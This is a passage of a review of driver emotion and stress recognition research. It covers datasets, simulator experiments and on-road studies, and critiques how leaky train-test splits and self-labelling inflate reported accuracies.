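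Jeong and Ko's own method reached 94.7% on KMU-FED. They used cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on one part of the data and testing on the rest, but they do not say whether the same driver could appear in both parts. The method reached 76.7% on MMI, another set of faces, where they do say that no person appeared in both parts. They attribute the better result on KMU-FED to even brightness and high resolution, but overlap between the drivers in the training and test data could also explain it.

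Later scores leave almost no room for improvement. *A Facial-Expression-Aware Edge AI System for Driver Safety Monitoring* lists earlier results between 95.92% and 99.50%. Chandrayan and Alvarez report a score of 100% for a 2024 system by Li, Luo and Zhang, but don't say how the data were split. Each image accounts for 0.09 percentage points, so the difference between 99.1% and 99.5% is about four images.

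Lu, Chang and colleagues (*LDR-Net*, 2026) tested the same model on KMU-FED in two ways. Its accuracy was 99.10% with a random split and averaged 86.24% when they held out one driver at a time. The error rate rose from about one image in 110 to about one in seven.

Accuracy also varied widely between the 12 drivers, with a standard deviation of 10.54 points. Lu and colleagues attribute this mainly to gaps in the dataset, since some drivers have no images of several emotions. The small number of sequences probably contributes too. An average driver has about 92 images from four or five sequences, so misreading one 20-image sequence lowers that driver's accuracy by more than 20 points.

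This spread gives a rough idea of the uncertainty in the InCarEmo result. If accuracy varied as much between InCarEmo's participants, an average over three people would have a standard error of about 6 points (10.54/√3), nearly as large as the gap between CAMEL-emotion and GPT-4o with text. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because all the models were tested on the same people, and a person whose emotions are hard to read would probably lower every model's score.

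### How a random split leaks information

Splitting video frames at random puts images of the same person in both training and test data, as *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) points out for a different task. It also puts nearly identical images in both sets. With a random 80/20 split, a test image from the middle of a sequence has a 96% chance of having at least one of its two neighbours in the training data. The model can then give the test image the label of the most similar training image.

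A model that has seen a person in training can learn what that person looks like when acting angry, which is easier than learning what anger looks like in general. Identity alone doesn't reveal the emotion if the person has acted all of them, but in KMU-FED some combinations of person and emotion are missing. Twelve people and six emotions make 72 combinations, and the 55 sequences cover at most 55 of them if each sequence shows one emotion. A model that recognises the driver can therefore rule out any emotions that driver never showed.

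Voice recordings have the same problem. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) took seven speech models from five papers and tested each with speakers who appeared in both the training and test data, then with new speakers. Accuracy fell in every case, by 6.9 to 63.1 points. The table gives some of their results alongside those of Lu and colleagues.

| Model | Recordings | Same people in training and test | New people in test |
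|---|---|---|---|
| LDR-Net | KMU-FED, 12 faces | 99.1% | 86.2% |
| Convolutional network | SAVEE, 4 voices | 88.1% | 25.0% |
| EmoFormer | EARS, 107 voices | 80.4% | 49.6% |
| wav2vec2 | RAVDESS, 24 voices | 84.7% | 70.8% |
| wav2vec2 | EMO-DB, 10 voices | 96.8% | 89.9% |

Baah-Mensah and Owusu interpret the losses as a measure of how much the models had memorised speakers. On SAVEE this probably explains only part of the loss, because removing one of the four speakers leaves only three to learn from. But EmoFormer lost 31 points on a set with 107 speakers, where a shortage of voices is a less likely cause. The wav2vec2 model lost least, possibly because earlier training on unlabelled speech had taught it features that vary less between speakers.

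Some of the original papers made the leak worse by adding altered copies of the recordings, for example at a different pitch, before splitting the data, so a model could train on a copy of a test clip. In the test with new speakers, Baah-Mensah and Owusu altered only the training clips.

Other kinds of data show the same pattern. In *Facial Emotion Recognition via Fusion of Deep and Handcrafted Features*, every method was less accurate on a set of face photographs when tested on new people. *Emotion Recognition from Physiological Signals Collected with a Wrist Device* found that results from wristband signals depended strongly on the person, and warned that high published accuracies may be too optimistic.

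If everyone watches the same sad video, a model can score well by recognising the video, even when it is tested on people it was not trained on. *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?* (2026) examined models that infer emotion from the brain's electrical activity while people watch videos. On one dataset, the models' internal features identified which video a person was watching 40% to 44% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from knowing only the emotion. These features carried over to new people.

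Scripts could create a similar shortcut in InCarEmo. Yang and colleagues describe splitting the data by person but not by dialogue. If participants in the training and test sets performed the same dialogue, the text model could have been trained on the test sentences and their labels.

### Turned heads, poor light and covered faces

Much of the engineering work aims to keep accuracy high when the image is poor. *Deep Neural Network Approach for Pose, Illumination, and Occlusion Invariant Driver Emotion Detection* (Sukhavasi, Sukhavasi and colleagues, 2022) compares two methods. One finds the face with an older detector and tracks points on it, while the other uses three neural networks in sequence to find the face and its landmarks.

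The second method raised accuracy on KMU-FED from 98.18% to 99.09%, equivalent to about ten more of the 1,106 images classified correctly. Sukhavasi and colleagues also changed the training settings between the two methods, so better face detection may not be the only cause. The faces in KMU-FED always point towards the camera, so the result is weak evidence of how the method handles turned heads. KDEF, a set of photographs of 70 people from five angles, is a better test of this. Accuracy there rose by 0.71 points, from 98.47% to 99.18%.

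LDR-Net is designed to handle turned and covered faces. It cuts out small patches around 98 facial landmarks, learns how the patches relate to one another, and combines this with a view of the whole face. Lu and colleagues tested it on photographs from the internet. Compared with a standard network, it raised accuracy by 2.04 points on partly covered faces, to 89.80%, and by 1.61 points on faces turned at least 45 degrees, to 92.65%.

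Its accuracy fell to 73.75% when it was trained on two collections and tested on a third, which contained 400 covered faces. Some of these pictures may be harder, but the 16-point difference between the two sets of covered faces is far larger than the gain from the new method. This suggests that domain shift, a difference between the training data and the conditions of use, can matter more than the design of the network.

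Results on InCarEmo don't establish how well these methods would work during real driving. The recordings include varied lighting, but Yang and colleagues give no separate accuracy for dark or noisy clips, though they name low light and noise as remaining challenges. Their experts also had participants re-record clips in which something covered the face. A parked car produces no vibration or moving shadows, and an actor in one doesn't need to check the mirrors. In a moving car, Jeong and Ko saw errors when the driver's head moved fast or turned abruptly and the software lost track of the facial landmarks.

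### Language models on in-car benchmarks

General-purpose vision-language models appeal to carmakers because one model can perform many tasks without special training for each, but their results on in-car recordings are uneven. Given video and text, GPT-4o scored 75.58% on emotion recognition in InCarEmo, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a smaller open model, scored 55.78%. On the fatigue clips, the smaller model did better, scoring 66.08% against GPT-4o's 37.89%.

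Lerch, Mulugurthi and colleagues (2026) found in *Vision-language Models for Driver Monitoring Systems* that three of these models also could not reliably describe the details of what drivers were doing. Training one of them on detailed descriptions helped, and the improvement carried over to a second dataset. This is encouraging for monitoring actions, which a person can check against the video, unlike feelings.

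Scores also depend on the prompt and the scoring method. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines a benchmark of 2,500 computer-generated portraits that psychology experts rated for 40 emotions. The benchmark's instructions require a model to list exactly 25 emotions per face, so a model that detects three must list 22 others and loses points for them. For the five emotions on which the experts agreed most, scoring the probability that a model assigned to each emotion, instead of its written list, moved the result from below to above the level of agreement between two experts. GPT-4o's 57.56% on InCarEmo might likewise change with a different prompt or scoring method. The people in the portrait benchmark do not exist, so even a perfect score on it would only measure agreement about how a face looks.

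Some newer systems analyze the road as well as the driver's emotion. *Multimodal Drivers' Emotion Recognition and Safety-Oriented Intervention for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Liu, Mengke and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses the driver's voice and images of the road to produce a safety warning followed by a supportive remark. The researchers found no public dataset for this task, so they combined emotional speech clips from one collection with road photographs from another and used a language model to write the target responses.

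Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these artificial pairs can test only whether the approach is feasible. Nothing in the photograph caused the emotion in the voice, and an angry voice may be paired with a picture of an empty road. The system therefore can't learn which traffic situations tend to make drivers angry. That would require recordings of drivers' reactions together with the events that provoked them.

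## Simulator experiments with induced emotion

Driving simulators allow a stricter test than acted expressions, because actors can look angry without feeling it. In a simulator, researchers can provoke an emotion, ask participants what they felt and compare the answers with the software's output. They can also stage a crash without hurting anyone and give every participant the same event at the same moment.

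### Ways to provoke an emotion

Drawing on an earlier review by Fakhrhosseini and Jeon, Oh and colleagues list methods of inducing emotion, including films, music, pictures, writing, imagination, social interaction and demanding tasks. In driving studies, researchers either create a mood before the drive or stage an event during it.

When researchers induce emotion with a film or a memory before the drive, they can compare angry and neutral driving on the same empty road. But the emotion is unrelated to what happens on the road, and it may fade once the driver has to steer. An event staged during the drive produces the kind of emotion a car would need to detect, but it also changes what the driver does. Someone about to crash stares at the other vehicle and braces for impact, and a classifier may learn to detect those reactions instead of fear.

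People often don't feel the emotion that researchers try to induce. For *Multimodal driver emotion recognition using motor activity and facial expressions* (2024), Espino-Salinas, Luna-García and colleagues asked 50 people to write about a happy, infuriating or sad event in their lives. The participants then recalled the event while driving a simulator and listening to matching music. Only 21 (42%) gave ratings of valence and arousal that fitted the intended emotion. Nine of these were happy, nine angry and three sad.

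Film clips seemed to work better for Li, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *A Spontaneous Driver Emotion Facial Expression (DEFE) Dataset for Intelligent Vehicles*. By their count, 52 of 60 drivers felt angry after the clip chosen to anger them. The two teams used different criteria for success, so the rates aren't directly comparable. People who have just watched an upsetting film can also guess which answer the researchers hope for. To guard against this, Zhang and colleagues told participants that the study was about how tasks during an automated drive affect later manual driving.

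### Riding towards a pedestrian

*Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest test of whether a face reveals that someone feels unsafe in a car. Thirty-two people rode in a simulator on a moving platform, which replayed the motion of a real car recorded on an airfield. They were passengers in an automated car that took a right-hand bend and braked for a stop sign. The car drove in either a calm or a dynamic style, and a pedestrian either crossed in front of it or didn't. Everyone experienced all four versions twice and continuously rated their comfort with a knob, from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) to 10 (extremely comfortable).

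Comfort fell as the car cornered and braked, then recovered. The pedestrian made no significant difference in the calm driving style but doubled the drop in comfort in the dynamic style, even though the car cornered and braked exactly as it did without the pedestrian.

The researchers analysed faces only in the dynamic ride with the pedestrian, where they expected the strongest reactions. They excluded eight of the 32 participants because their comfort ratings were inconsistent or because the software could not read their expressions reliably, for reasons that included glasses, a lowered head and skin tone. For 15 of the remaining 24, the software labelled the face neutral throughout both rides. Among the other nine, a happy expression appeared in eight and surprise in four. Fear was never the dominant expression, but with only 24 people, this result is compatible with a true rate of up to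 about 12%.

The happy expressions typically came after the pedestrian had crossed, and van Elburg and colleagues suggest that they showed relief. An automated car that adjusted its driving to its passengers' faces might therefore treat these expressions as a sign that the passengers had enjoyed the hard braking.

The software could account for some of this, since the network often mistakes fear for sadness or surprise. The team tried a second network, but it labelled even deliberately exaggerated expressions neutral. When the researchers watched the recordings themselves, they found no visible reaction that the first network had missed, so most of the faces apparently did stay still. Small movements may have escaped both the network and the researchers, because some participants wore large eye-tracking glasses, the camera was often above eye level and the monitor was the only source of light.

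The knob also measured comfort rather than fear. Many participants said they had enjoyed the experience, and nobody pressed the emergency stop button. Some may have been uncomfortable without being afraid, in which case the software was right not to detect fear. The experiment is good evidence that people can feel discomfort without showing it on their faces, but it can't show how the same people would look if they were terrified.

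Repetition weakened the facial reactions further. Before the last four rides, the researchers falsely told participants that the car might hit the pedestrian. Even so, only one of the nine people who had reacted earlier did so again with the same intensity. Of the other eight, four reacted less strongly and four did not react in a similar way, while the comfort ratings stayed fairly consistent. The researchers see this as a reason to avoid repeated events in experiments. The effect also matters for emotion recognition in real cars, since commuters pass the same junctions every day.

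### Other studies of passengers' faces

Wintersberger, Riener and Frison (2016), in *Automated Driving System, Male, or Female Driver*, studied passengers in a moving simulator during critical driving situations. According to van Elburg and colleagues, the software classified 94.3% of 31,180 face images as neutral, 4.4% as happy, 0.2% as surprised and none as fearful.

Such percentages are hard to interpret because emotional expressions are brief. If a passenger looked frightened for two seconds during a 40-second ride, 95% of the images could still correctly show a neutral face. The 15 people with no detectable reaction are therefore stronger evidence than the share of neutral images. Wintersberger and colleagues also found that facial expressions differed significantly depending on whether passengers believed a man, a woman or an automated system was driving, while heart-rate variability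 did not. Facial expressions can therefore provide some information even when the face looks neutral most of the time.

Zhang and colleagues also got a more favourable result for the face in the simulated crash described earlier. A loud collision is a much stronger event than a car stopping in time. Zhang and colleagues also measured individual muscle movements, which van Elburg and colleagues suggest might be a more sensitive measure than the whole expressions their own network classified.

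Zhang and colleagues compared averages across 37 people and did not test how often software could recognise fear in one person. They lost ten of their original 50 volunteers because of technical problems with face detection, even though a strip of lights kept the lighting constant. They argue that a camera alone isn't enough to determine how a car should respond, because the fear might come from the car's driving or from something said on the phone. In their view, the car should check for a dangerous event on the road and, if it finds none, could ask the driver what is wrong.

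Researchers disagree about skin conductance as well. *Multi-camera Face Tracking for Estimating User's Discomfort with Automated Vehicle Operations*, by Beggiato, Rauh and Krems, reports face tracking on video of 81 people in two simulator studies. Van Elburg and colleagues describe a project led by Beggiato in which facial analysis indicated surprise and tension when the car came close to other vehicles. In the same project, skin conductance results were inconclusive and depended on electrode placement. Wider pupils and less frequent blinking were better signs of discomfort.

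### Predicting discomfort without the face

Van Elburg and colleagues also tried to predict the position of the comfort knob from the car's motion and the passenger's skin conductance. Their neural network used five seconds of data to estimate the comfort rating at the end of that period. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within one point of the true rating for ratings in the middle of the scale, or within two points for ratings at either end.

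| Input | Average error, in points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle motion | 1.33 | 62.9% |
| Skin conductance | 1.66 | 55.5% |
| Both | 1.35 | 65.1% |

The researchers got these figures by training the network on 80% of the data and testing it on the rest. Every ride in the same style had the same accelerations, so the test data included motion almost identical to the training data. The researchers acknowledge that this split can't really test the model's validity.

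They then trained the network repeatedly, each time leaving out one of 14 participants and predicting that person's ratings. With both vehicle motion and skin conductance as inputs, the correlation between predicted and reported ratings was positive and statistically significant for all 14. With skin conductance alone, it was positive for all 14 but significant for only 11. The paper does not give the size of these correlations, but reports that they were much stronger for vehicle motion than for skin conductance, and that adding skin conductance to vehicle motion made little difference.

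This tests the model on new people but not on new rides. If most passengers turn the knob down at the same bend, a network can learn to predict a low rating there without learning anything about the individual. The car's motion sensors would be enough for this prediction. To show that skin conductance adds information, researchers would need to test the model on an unfamiliar route, or show that it identifies which passengers are more uncomfortable than others on the same ride.

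Van Elburg and colleagues are more favourable, concluding that skin conductance consistently followed discomfort and is more reliable than the face. In support, they report that a simple classifier distinguished calm from dynamic rides by the largest peak in skin conductance, with an average accuracy of 74.3%. But the dynamic ride also shook participants more, and movement can disturb the electrodes. A fairer test would compare dynamic rides with and without the pedestrian, because those differed in discomfort but hardly in motion.

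### The DEFE dataset

Li and colleagues wanted to record emotions that people felt while driving. Two assistants, with help from two experts, narrowed more than 500 film clips down to 18, and at least 35 people rated each one. The final three clips showed parents helping their children with homework (to induce happiness), cruel wartime experiments on humans (to induce anger) and a man driving through a city without incident (to induce a neutral state).

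Each of the 60 drivers watched the film clips in random order. After each clip, they drove three kilometres along a straight simulated motorway at about 80 km/h, then rated how they had felt during the drive. Li and colleagues used these ratings as the ground truth and dropped drives in which the driver had not felt the intended emotion. This left 164 30-second recordings of drivers, of which 52 were angry, 56 happy and 56 neutral. Li and colleagues call the expressions spontaneous, but the usual term is "induced", since the films provoked them.

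The best network distinguished the three states with 90.34% accuracy, while a simpler classifier reached 53.08%. Li and colleagues do not say whether they tested the best network on drivers who were not in its training data. The dataset contains 17,310 images, or about 106 per clip, so the high accuracy could come from the same kind of data leakage as in the random split of KMU-FED.

Their other results make this explanation more plausible. The network predicted drivers' arousal ratings on a nine-point scale with 91.54% accuracy, and the intensity of their anger on a five-point scale with 97.60%. A face probably doesn't reveal a driver's exact questionnaire rating more clearly than it reveals whether the driver is angry or happy, and Li and colleagues noticed only a tiny difference between some angry and neutral faces. But a network that recognised the clip would also predict the rating correctly.

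The women in DEFE were also compared with photographs of ten Japanese women posing the same emotions. Software detected lowered brows in 7% of the angry driving images and 43% of the posed ones. It detected raised lip corners in 18% of the happy driving images and 48% of the posed ones. But it detected tightened eyelids, also part of the textbook angry face, in 47% of the angry driving images and none of the posed ones.

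Li and colleagues believe that concentrating on the road suppresses facial expressions. They may be right, but the women in the photographs were posing and weren't driving, so the comparison can't separate the effects of posing and driving. Filming the same people after the same clips, with and without a driving task, could separate them. Whatever the cause, a system trained on posed photographs would rely on lowered brows, which angry drivers seldom show.

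### Faces and skin conductance in DRER

Oh and colleagues built DRER, the system described earlier, which raised accuracy from about 40% to 86.8% by combining facial expression with skin conductance. To induce each of eight emotions, they had thirteen people watch a film and write about a related experience of their own. The participants then drove for about five minutes in a moving simulator built around a Hyundai saloon. Before the drive, the researchers asked participants how they felt, but they used the intended emotion as the label.

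One network, trained on photographs from the internet, estimated valence and arousal from the driver's face. A second network received these two numbers and the skin conductance, averaged over a tenth of a second, and chose one of the eight emotions. Oh and colleagues adjusted each number for the driver's own average and range. A car would need to record a driver in many moods before it could make the same adjustment.

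The experiment produced about 3,000 sets of three numbers from each of 104 drives (13 people times eight emotions). Oh and colleagues pooled them and used 80% for training and 20% for testing. Skin conductance barely changes in a tenth of a second, so a random split would again put nearly identical readings in both the training and test data. The network may therefore have learned to recognise the 104 drives rather than the eight emotions.

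The effect of network size is consistent with this suspicion. A larger network raised accuracy from 65.8% to 88.0% with both inputs, but by about three percentage points with only the face or only skin conductance. A combination of three numbers can identify a drive more precisely than one number can, and a larger network can memorise more combinations.

Participants came on several occasions, and each main session covered two similar emotions. Differences in electrode contact or skin hydration between sessions could therefore also have helped the network identify the emotion.

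Oh and colleagues expect their system to be more reliable than systems that use only the face. They add that the simulator's surroundings were completely controlled and that the system would need data from real vehicles to become more robust.

### Anger and frustration in new drivers

The studies by Li, Oh, Espino-Salinas and their respective colleagues do not report how accurately their systems recognise anger in new drivers. Espino-Salinas and colleagues combined facial data with steering and pedal movements and reached 96% accuracy on four states. They ran five rounds of testing on pooled samples, but do not say that they kept the drivers used for training separate from those used for testing. Accuracy was at least 99% in four rounds and 85% in the fifth, when the system recognised none of the sad samples. All the sad samples came from three people.

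They had also dropped participants who did not feel the intended emotion, and checked that the remaining faces showed the expected expressions. This is sensible for getting clean training data, but it removes the drivers whose emotions are hardest to recognize. A driver who was furious but kept a neutral face, like most of the uncomfortable passengers in the pedestrian experiment, would be excluded, so the system's failure to detect that anger would not affect its results.

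Results for frustration are weaker. *Recognizing Frustration of Drivers From Face Video Recordings and Brain Activation Measurements* (Ihme, Unni and colleagues, 2018) induced frustration by putting drivers under time pressure and then blocking their progress. Software distinguished frustrated from neutral faces with an average accuracy of almost 62%, and 78% for the participants it classified best. Frustrated drivers more often combined a wrinkled nose, a raised chin, and puckered, pressed lips.

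In a second experiment, Ihme and colleagues measured brain activity by shining near-infrared light through the scalp. Average accuracy rose to almost 78%, and reached 95% for the best two participants. Brain activity evidently reflected frustration that the face often did not show, but few drivers would wear a cap of optical sensors for everyday driving.

The best available figure for drivers outside the training data in a simulator is the 86.6% that Valergaki and colleagues obtained for stress, though it may partly reflect distraction from texting. For anger, a rough guide is the drop of about 13 points that Lu and colleagues found when they tested recognition of acted expressions on new people. The drop could be larger for drivers, because their real expressions are fainter than acted ones.

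### What a simulator leaves out

Some of the missing conditions, such as real danger, would make emotion easier to detect on a real road, and others would make it harder. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that participants showed no fear partly because they knew they were in a simulator. A passenger whose car nearly hits a child might look frightened in a way that nobody in a laboratory does, so the study's negative result may not apply to the most serious events.

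In a real car, sunlight and vibration would mostly make detection harder. The simulator participants had no low sun in their eyes or tree shadows moving across their faces. Li and colleagues imitated vibration with a loudspeaker under the seat of a simulator that did not move. Van Elburg and colleagues used a platform that reproduced the car's motion better. Even there, they discarded the skin conductance data of six people, almost a fifth of the sample, because the signal fell implausibly low, perhaps when the electrodes lost contact.

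Participants also drove for only a little over two minutes at a time in DEFE and about five in DRER, which is too short for boredom or irritation to build up as it does over an afternoon in traffic. None of them had chosen the trip, and a study participant, who gets paid either way, has less reason to be angry at a red light than a driver who is late for a job interview. Researchers can imitate this pressure with deadlines, as Ihme and colleagues did, but the stakes remain small.

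Zhang and colleagues defend simulators, arguing that their results generally carry over to real driving. But the studies they cite compared driving errors and the effects of alcohol, and emotional responses may not carry over as well.

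## Tests with drivers on real roads

On a real road, the driver is trying to get somewhere, other cars pose a real danger, and the light can change within a second. Researchers lose most of the control they have in a simulator. They can't plan when a driver will get angry, so they mostly record neutral driving, and they usually have to find out afterwards what the driver felt. Published accuracies range from 0% for fear to 100% for happiness and depend heavily on how the researchers labelled and divided the data.

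### Spontaneous expressions in Chongqing

Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *On-Road Driver Emotion Recognition Using Facial Expression*, wanted to record the facial expressions that traffic itself provokes. Twenty-five people aged 21 to 31, 20 of them men, each drove for about 90 minutes through the Chinese city of Chongqing, on routes that included tunnels, bridges, highways and crowded crossings. Some drives took place at night, and 18 of the drivers wore glasses. One dashcam filmed the driver's face and another filmed the road.

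The team then cut each recording into three-second clips that showed the driver's face and the road side by side, and drivers labelled each of their own clips as angry, disgusted, afraid, happy, sad, surprised or neutral. The spontaneous emotions and the drivers' own labels make this dataset more realistic than the acted and film-induced recordings described earlier.

Self-labelling has its own weaknesses. Ninety minutes contain 1,800 three-second clips, and few people can remember their feelings in such detail. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the delay between driving and labelling may have caused errors. They showed the road because it helped drivers judge subtle expressions, but a driver who sees a lorry cut in may also assume they were angry, so that the label partly reflects the traffic.

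The network that Xiao and colleagues recommend reached 96.6% accuracy. They pooled the images from all drivers, used about 12,400 for training and 3,100 for testing, and do not report keeping any driver out of the training set. Images from the same three-second clip could therefore appear in both sets, as in the random splits of KMU-FED.

Before dividing the data into training and test sets, the team also added copies of the rarer expressions, altered only in rotation, brightness or contrast. For angry, frightened, sad and surprised faces, there were about 90% as many copies as originals. A test image could therefore be a slightly tilted version of a training image, the same fault that Baah-Mensah and Owusu found in speech research. The step also removed some neutral images. Without it, the F1 score fell by 4.6%. Xiao and colleagues say the step made the data more balanced and varied, but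 having fewer near-duplicates in the test set would also lower the score.

The drivers rarely reported any emotion. The software kept one neutral image in ten, which left 6,265 neutral images, so roughly 62,650 of the original 69,923 images, or 90%, must have been neutral. Neutral images made up 40% of the rebalanced data. A program that always answered "neutral" would therefore score about 40% on this test and about 90% on the drives themselves.

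Fear was especially rare. The rebalanced data contained 464 frightened faces, which implies only about 240 before copying. Xiao and colleagues report that quite a few drivers rarely showed any emotion, and that this lack of variety made the task easier for the network. If only a few drivers looked frightened, recognising those drivers would help a network identify fear.

It is unknown how much accuracy would fall with new drivers on the road. In the acted KMU-FED recordings, it fell by about 13 points. A larger fall seems likely on the road, because Xiao and colleagues found that expressions there were less uniform than those in the laboratory.

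Their comparison of day and night is more informative. They tested the network on 140 daytime and 140 night-time images, with 20 per emotion in each set. Accuracy was lower at night, but improved greatly when the training data included night images. A carmaker's system trained only on daytime faces would probably do worse after dark.

### New faces in Ecuador

In *Driver Monitoring System Using Computer Vision for Real-Time Detection of Fatigue*, Zambrano, Arias and colleagues (2026) tested a network on people who were not in its training data. They trained it on RAF-DB, a general collection of about 30,000 labelled faces, then tested it on 27 Ecuadorian drivers aged 24 to 50, using an ordinary USB camera in a car.

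| Emotion | Recognised | Equivalent number of drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 100% | 27 of 27 |
| Anger or disgust | 96.3% | 26 of 27 |
| Surprise | 92.6% | 25 of 27 |
| Sadness | 66.7% | 18 of 27 |
| Fear | 0% | 0 of 27 |

Zambrano and colleagues do not explain how the emotions arose or who labeled them. Each percentage matches a whole number of drivers out of 27, as if every driver had shown every emotion once. Spontaneous emotions are unlikely to occur so evenly, and the participants faked their yawns, so they probably acted the emotions on request too, with the requested emotion as the label.

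The study's abstract mentions "real and simulated driving environments", but its discussion of limitations describes short sessions in "simulated or static driving conditions". These sessions are therefore closer to the acted dialogues in parked cars than to a road test. The result still has an advantage over the Chongqing result because the network had not trained on the test subjects.

Zambrano and colleagues attribute the failure to recognise fear to the training pictures, which show far more dramatic fear than people display at the wheel. The participants may instead have been bad at pretending to be afraid in a parked car. With only 27 drivers, the true recognition rate could be as high as about 11%.

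The study gives no figure for how often the software detected an emotion in a neutral face. This matters because a system can detect every real event and still raise many false alarms. In the study's distraction tests, the system detected all 108 deliberate glances away from the road, but it also classified seven of the 27 people as distracted when they were looking straight ahead.

Zambrano and colleagues also found a modest use for the emotion output. Laughing narrows the eyes, which a drowsiness detector can mistake for sleepiness, so the system checks the driver's expression before it raises an alarm. This only requires the system to recognise a laugh, not to determine whether the driver is really happy.

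Neither study measured how well a system recognises spontaneous emotion in a new driver, which is what a buyer would want to know. The Chongqing drivers' emotions were spontaneous, but the network had probably been trained on data from the same people. The Ecuador study tested the system on new drivers, whose emotions were probably acted.

### Stress on the streets of Boston

Jennifer Healey and Rosalind Picard published the best-known experiment on bodily signals in real traffic, *Detecting stress during real-world driving tasks using physiological sensors*, in 2005. According to *Detection of Real-world Driving-induced Affective State Using Physiological Signals* (Lopez-Martinez, El-Haouij and Picard, 2019), its participants rested for 15 minutes, drove a set route that alternated between city streets and highways, and rested again. The data cover 20 miles of driving in greater Boston.

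Healey and Picard measured drivers' skin conductance with electrodes on the hand and foot, and used other sensors to record the heart's electrical activity, muscle activity and breathing. They used five-minute stretches of these signals to distinguish low, medium and high stress with about 97% accuracy. Skin conductance and heart rate correlated most closely with stress.

The labels came from the type of road. Rest counted as low stress, highway driving as medium and city driving as high. To check this assumption, experts scored signs of stress in videos of the drives, and their scores correlated with the type of road. This suggests that city driving was more stressful on average, but a driver waiting calmly at a red light in the city was still labeled "high".

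Rest and city driving also differ in ways unrelated to emotion. A city driver steers, works the pedals and watches for pedestrians, all of which can affect the heart and skin, so software could score well by detecting this activity. Data from the car's speedometer and map could distinguish the three conditions almost perfectly without any electrodes. But those data can't show whether one driver finds a street more stressful than other drivers do, and labels that are the same for everyone on that street can't be used to test this either.

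Healey and Picard showed that researchers could collect usable bodily signals in traffic. Recordings from 17 of their 24 drives are public, and other teams still use them to compare methods.

### Three road datasets compared

Lopez-Martinez and colleagues tested one method on the Boston drives and two later datasets. In Stuttgart, ten people drove their own cars, then watched the video and rated their workload. In Tunisia, ten people made 13 drives under the Boston procedure while an observer in the back seat rated their stress with a slider. The drivers later corrected these ratings while watching the video. The Tunisian labels are probably the best of the three, because they combine an observer's judgement during the drive with the driver's own account.

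The researchers used only heart rate and skin conductance, divided into 30-second windows. They kept only the windows with low or high stress. In the Stuttgart and Tunisian data, this meant dropping every window whose average score fell in the middle third of the scale. They then balanced the two classes, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

Researchers compared ordinary classifiers with a method that first grouped drives by how the driver's body responded to stress. The method then trained a related classifier for each group, so that data from one group could inform the classifiers for the others.

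| Dataset | Drives | Source of the label | Best ordinary classifier | Best grouped method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 17 | Type of road | 85% | 93% |
| Stuttgart | 10 | Driver's later rating of workload | 64% | 71% |
| Tunisia | 13 | Observer's rating, corrected by the driver | 70% | 83% |

Accuracy was highest when labels were based on the type of road. In the Boston data, leaving out highway driving meant that classifiers only had to distinguish city driving from rest. The Tunisian drives followed the same procedure, but their labels were based on people's judgements, and the ordinary classifiers were 15 points less accurate. The labels may not explain the whole difference, because the Tunisian team measured skin conductance at the wrist instead of the hand and foot.

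The Stuttgart result is hard to trust. The best model had a reported precision of 46%, recall of 48% and accuracy of 71%. In a balanced test, a precision below 50% means more false alarms than correct detections, so accuracy should also be below 50%. Averaging over ten rounds of testing may have caused the mismatch. The set contained only 194 windows, or about 19 per round.

None of these figures comes from a test on unseen drivers. To assign a drive to a group, the method needs windows from that drive already labelled "high stress", so it could not detect stress in a new drive without such labels. Neighbouring windows also overlapped by 15 seconds, and Lopez-Martinez and colleagues do not describe keeping them on the same side of the split, so even the figures for the ordinary classifiers may be too high.

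A stricter test would train a model on the Boston data and try it on the Tunisian data, which were collected with the same procedure but different drivers, sensors and roads. In the closest experiment described earlier, Valergaki and colleagues' classifier used only bodily signals and did no better than chance on new people in a simulator. However, it did not use skin conductance from the hand or wrist. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues found skin conductance generally more useful than heart rate, so a test that included it might go better.

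### Effort, heat and movement

Skin conductance may be the more useful signal, but driving disturbs it more. Xiao and colleagues chose a camera partly for this reason. They note that even mild exercise can alter skin conductance considerably, and drivers constantly move their hands and feet, where the electrodes usually sit. Gripping the wheel harder also presses an electrode against the skin, which can change the reading without any change in sweating.

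Cabin temperature is another problem, since people sweat to cool down. A driver who gets into a car that has been parked in the sun may show rising skin conductance while feeling content. The Tunisian team recorded temperature and humidity in the car, and the Stuttgart team recorded acceleration. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues used none of these measurements, though a carmaker could use them to correct for heat and movement.

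Mental effort is harder to correct for because no sensor measures it separately from emotion. The Stuttgart drivers rated their workload, and Lopez-Martinez and colleagues treated a high rating as high stress. But a driver may concentrate hard on a mountain road and enjoy it. The Stuttgart team had people drive their own cars because an unfamiliar car adds to the workload at first. A system might therefore mistake the effort of learning a rental car's controls for stress.

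In *How are Drivers' Stress Levels and Emotions Associated with the Driving Context?*, Tavakoli, Lai and colleagues (2022) compared drivers' heart rate and machine-read facial expressions with what was happening on the road during everyday driving, and found that both varied with traffic. Heart rate rose most, and negative expressions were most common, around large vehicles such as trucks and buses. Sudden rises in heart rate were more frequent when the car ahead was close or its distance kept changing. At higher speeds, which often meant highways, the software detected more positive expressions and less facial movement.

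These patterns could arise because trucks and short gaps make drivers uneasy, or just because they demand more attention, since concentration can raise the heart rate and lower the brows. To separate effort from emotion, researchers would need to ask drivers about each.

Pressure sensors in the seat would avoid the problems of grip and light. In *Driver Anxiety Detection Based on Seated Pressure Characteristics*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) made 30 drivers anxious by having them count backwards from 1,000 in threes, a task presented as part of an intelligence test. The drivers pressed harder on the seat and shifted their weight more than when they were calm. But they were in a simulator that did not move, and they never had to brake for a real car. On a real road, bends and potholes would also shift the driver's weight.

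### Glare, sunglasses and conversation

SHRP 2, a large American study of everyday driving, gives an idea of how often a camera fails to get a clear view of the driver. Researchers fitted volunteers' own vehicles with cameras, radar and other sensors, and recorded their trips. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity, later checked the recordings of 905 crashes for signs of drowsiness.

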